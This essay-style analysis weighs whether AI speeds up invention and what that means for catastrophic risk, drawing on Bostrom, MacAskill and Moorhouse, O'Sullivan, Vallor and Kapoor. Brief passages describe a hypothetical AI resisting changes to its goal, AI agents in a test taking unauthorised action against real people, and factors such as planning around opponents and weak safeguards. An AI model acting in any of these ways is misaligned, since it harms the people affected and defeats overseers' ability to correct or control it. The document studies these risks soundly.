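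Some hazards may arrive before a superintelligence that could help with them, and some solutions are possible only in advance. This is a reason to work now on problems other than alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem to solve now, because an aligned superintelligence can deal with everything else and nothing else will matter if alignment fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in spending years searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

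Suppose the US and China both want to build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree to share it whoever wins. They would have to agree before either wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign. This reasoning about incentives seems right, but the agreement would also need a way to make the winner keep its promise.

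### Does it matter what comes first?

AI could also reduce other risks. Bostrom's example in 2003 was advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and could be disastrous in a war. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology, so they face only the risk from superintelligence.

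Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%. The total risk is 28% if nanotechnology comes first, but 20% if superintelligence comes first and eliminates the risk from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that it was probably best to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Care and speed can conflict, however. In this example, rushing to build superintelligence first is worthwhile only if it adds less than eight percentage points to the 20% risk. Waiting may also add little risk. If all the other dangers together carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about 1%, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the superintelligence risk from 20% to 19%.

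Premise 3 creates another difficulty for Bostrom's argument. He treats superintelligence and nanotechnology as if one could simply arrive before the other, but AI systems well short of superintelligence might speed up nanotechnology too. Developing AI faster could then bring forward the danger that superintelligence was supposed to prevent.

### AI with aims of its own

A mistake in an AI system's original goal could be permanent, even if the system is brilliant at inventing things and has no wish to harm anyone. Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, for example, would resist attempts to change its goal, because a change would lead to fewer paperclips.

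Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, identify factors to examine when assessing the danger from an AI system that acts by itself:

- what it is able to do
- how much it can do without human approval
- its access to tools, or to people who act on its advice
- how long it can keep working towards something
- how well it can plan around people who oppose it
- how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended
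- how weak the safeguards are

Not every disaster would involve all of these, since even a brief error can do lasting damage. But extinction would take more than a failure of safeguards. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why no group would survive.

The claim that AI acts on invention is mainly about what AI systems can do. A hostile system that could invent new weapons would be harder to stop than one limited to weapons people already understand, but the ability to invent is no reason to expect a system to be hostile. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This is good evidence that AI can exceed its instructions, but much weaker evidence that it has lasting aims of its own.

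### Lessons from nuclear power, aviation and electricity

Governments can borrow rules and risk estimates from earlier technologies, but some of these depend on features that AI may not share.

| Earlier technology | What helps people control it | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactors need rare materials and large sites that inspectors can visit | Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, though running it takes chips |
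| Aviation | Investigators learn from each crash, and similar aircraft fly for decades | A company may replace a model before anyone finishes investigating its failure |
| Electricity | Fuses and wiring standards keep most faults local | Thousands of organisations may use one model with the same flaw |

If AI changes the pace of invention, past accident rates will be a poor guide to future risk. An airline can estimate the risk of engine failure from millions of flights with similar engines, but an AI company's safety record may cover models it no longer uses. The broader historical record also offers limited reassurance, because a hundred years in which no invention destroyed civilisation are compatible with a risk of up to about 3% a year. If AI produced ten years' worth of inventions in one year, the risk in that year could be several times higher.

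Risk estimates can quickly go out of date, for example in cybersecurity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC thinks that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. A government that takes five years to write a rule can't rely on estimates that last about a year. But this doesn't prove that AI is a different kind of technology, since ordinary new methods of attack can also make old estimates useless.

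If the argument fails and AI is more like electricity, regulators can mostly handle each use separately. A medical regulator could assess AI that reads scans, and insurers could set prices from past claims. Strict general limits on AI would then do a lot of harm by delaying useful products to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway.

Even then, a model that can break into protected networks would need tighter control than a light bulb. If the argument is right, some of the old methods would still help. Companies could report AI failures the way airlines report near misses, provided that investigators worked much faster. Inspectors could count advanced chips, which are far harder to copy than software. It makes more sense to compare AI with other technologies feature by feature than to choose a single one as its equivalent.

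### Does the argument treat technology as fate?

In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence hides human choices. He says company leaders describe AI as a force of nature, although it results from decisions about money and power. When they say nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He also argues that their warnings make them look indispensable, and that their predictions attract investment that helps make those predictions come true.

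He also argues that fear of future machines draws attention away from people AI harms now, such as warehouse workers under constant monitoring and moderators who watch violent videos to train filters. His examples show that these harms are real and that governments have paid a lot of attention to future systems, but not that workers would have been better protected if governments had worried less about superintelligence.

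O'Sullivan's criticism does apply to Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival. Bostrom assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risk. If people can choose not to build it, or to wait until they know how to build it safely, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that assumption. Conclusion 5 describes how AI would affect other fields if people built and used it, which is a reason to give the public more say in whether to do so. O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Both proposals are more important if AI can speed up every other technology.

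Several critics of the economics of AI accept that the technology is unusual. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that no earlier technology could speed up its own development by itself. They still see the pursuit of endless economic growth as a main source of the danger, and would prioritize AI tools over independent agents. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks, but thinks AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation.

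O'Sullivan is less convincing when he says that human-level AI always stays a couple of decades away. O'Neill and colleagues report that in 2020, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2062. In early 2025 they expected it in mid-2030, and in April 2026 they expected it in 2032. Despite the recent slip of a year or two, the expected wait fell from about 42 years in 2020 to about six in 2026.

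Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She argues that a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence doesn't become more than human by solving problems faster. She agrees that governments urgently need to control powerful, unreliable AI systems, but thinks they can make that case without calling the systems superhuman.

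She's right that the word is unnecessary. The argument about invention needs only machines that are good at research, and a program with no inner life can still find a weakness in a computer network. But her concern about human agency is relevant to risk, because people who believe machines are better than them in every way may hand over decisions they ought to keep.

### Does AI have to be fundamentally different?

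Sienicki and Sienicki think it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. Automated planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories, and engineers have used simulations in design for decades. In their view, AI differs because one general model can combine many of these abilities, connect them to outside tools and use them on a wide range of tasks.

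The analysis also suggests that people can take the risk seriously without first settling whether AI is a different kind of technology. Someone who used AI to attack a power grid could do enormous damage even if the AI were an ordinary tool.

The best reply is that a technology built from familiar parts can still cross a threshold. Research that is 99% automated depends on people, but fully automated research doesn't, even if every program involved has a long history. Whether AI crosses that threshold affects how much danger to expect and how soon. People can decide that precautions are needed without knowing whether AI is a different kind of technology, but they need some idea of how large the danger could be to plan those precautions.

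### Would resilience be a better use of effort?

Kapoor and colleagues see alignment as only one of many defences against AI's risks, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected. They argue that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics focus on slowing AI down because they share its leaders' belief that capability decides everything. Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when people who would misuse a model have one. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, an obedient AI or an AI out of control.

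The argument that AI acts on invention strengthens the case for resilience, because people who get less warning depend more on defences they have already built. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new diseases and installing indoor ultraviolet lights to protect against them, all of which take time to put in place.

Concern about AI has also brought in some money for this work. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, use of their models and technical support. The lab shows that fear of advanced AI can lead to funding for defences that would be useful anyway, though one laboratory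 doesn't show that resilience gets its fair share.

Resilience works less well against an opponent that can plan than against a natural disaster such as a flood. A capable attacker looks for weak points, and an AI system with aims of its own might keep looking for them while people were still repairing the damage from its last attack. Backups and stockpiles would make such a system less dangerous, but people would also need ways to detect it, limit its access and shut it down.
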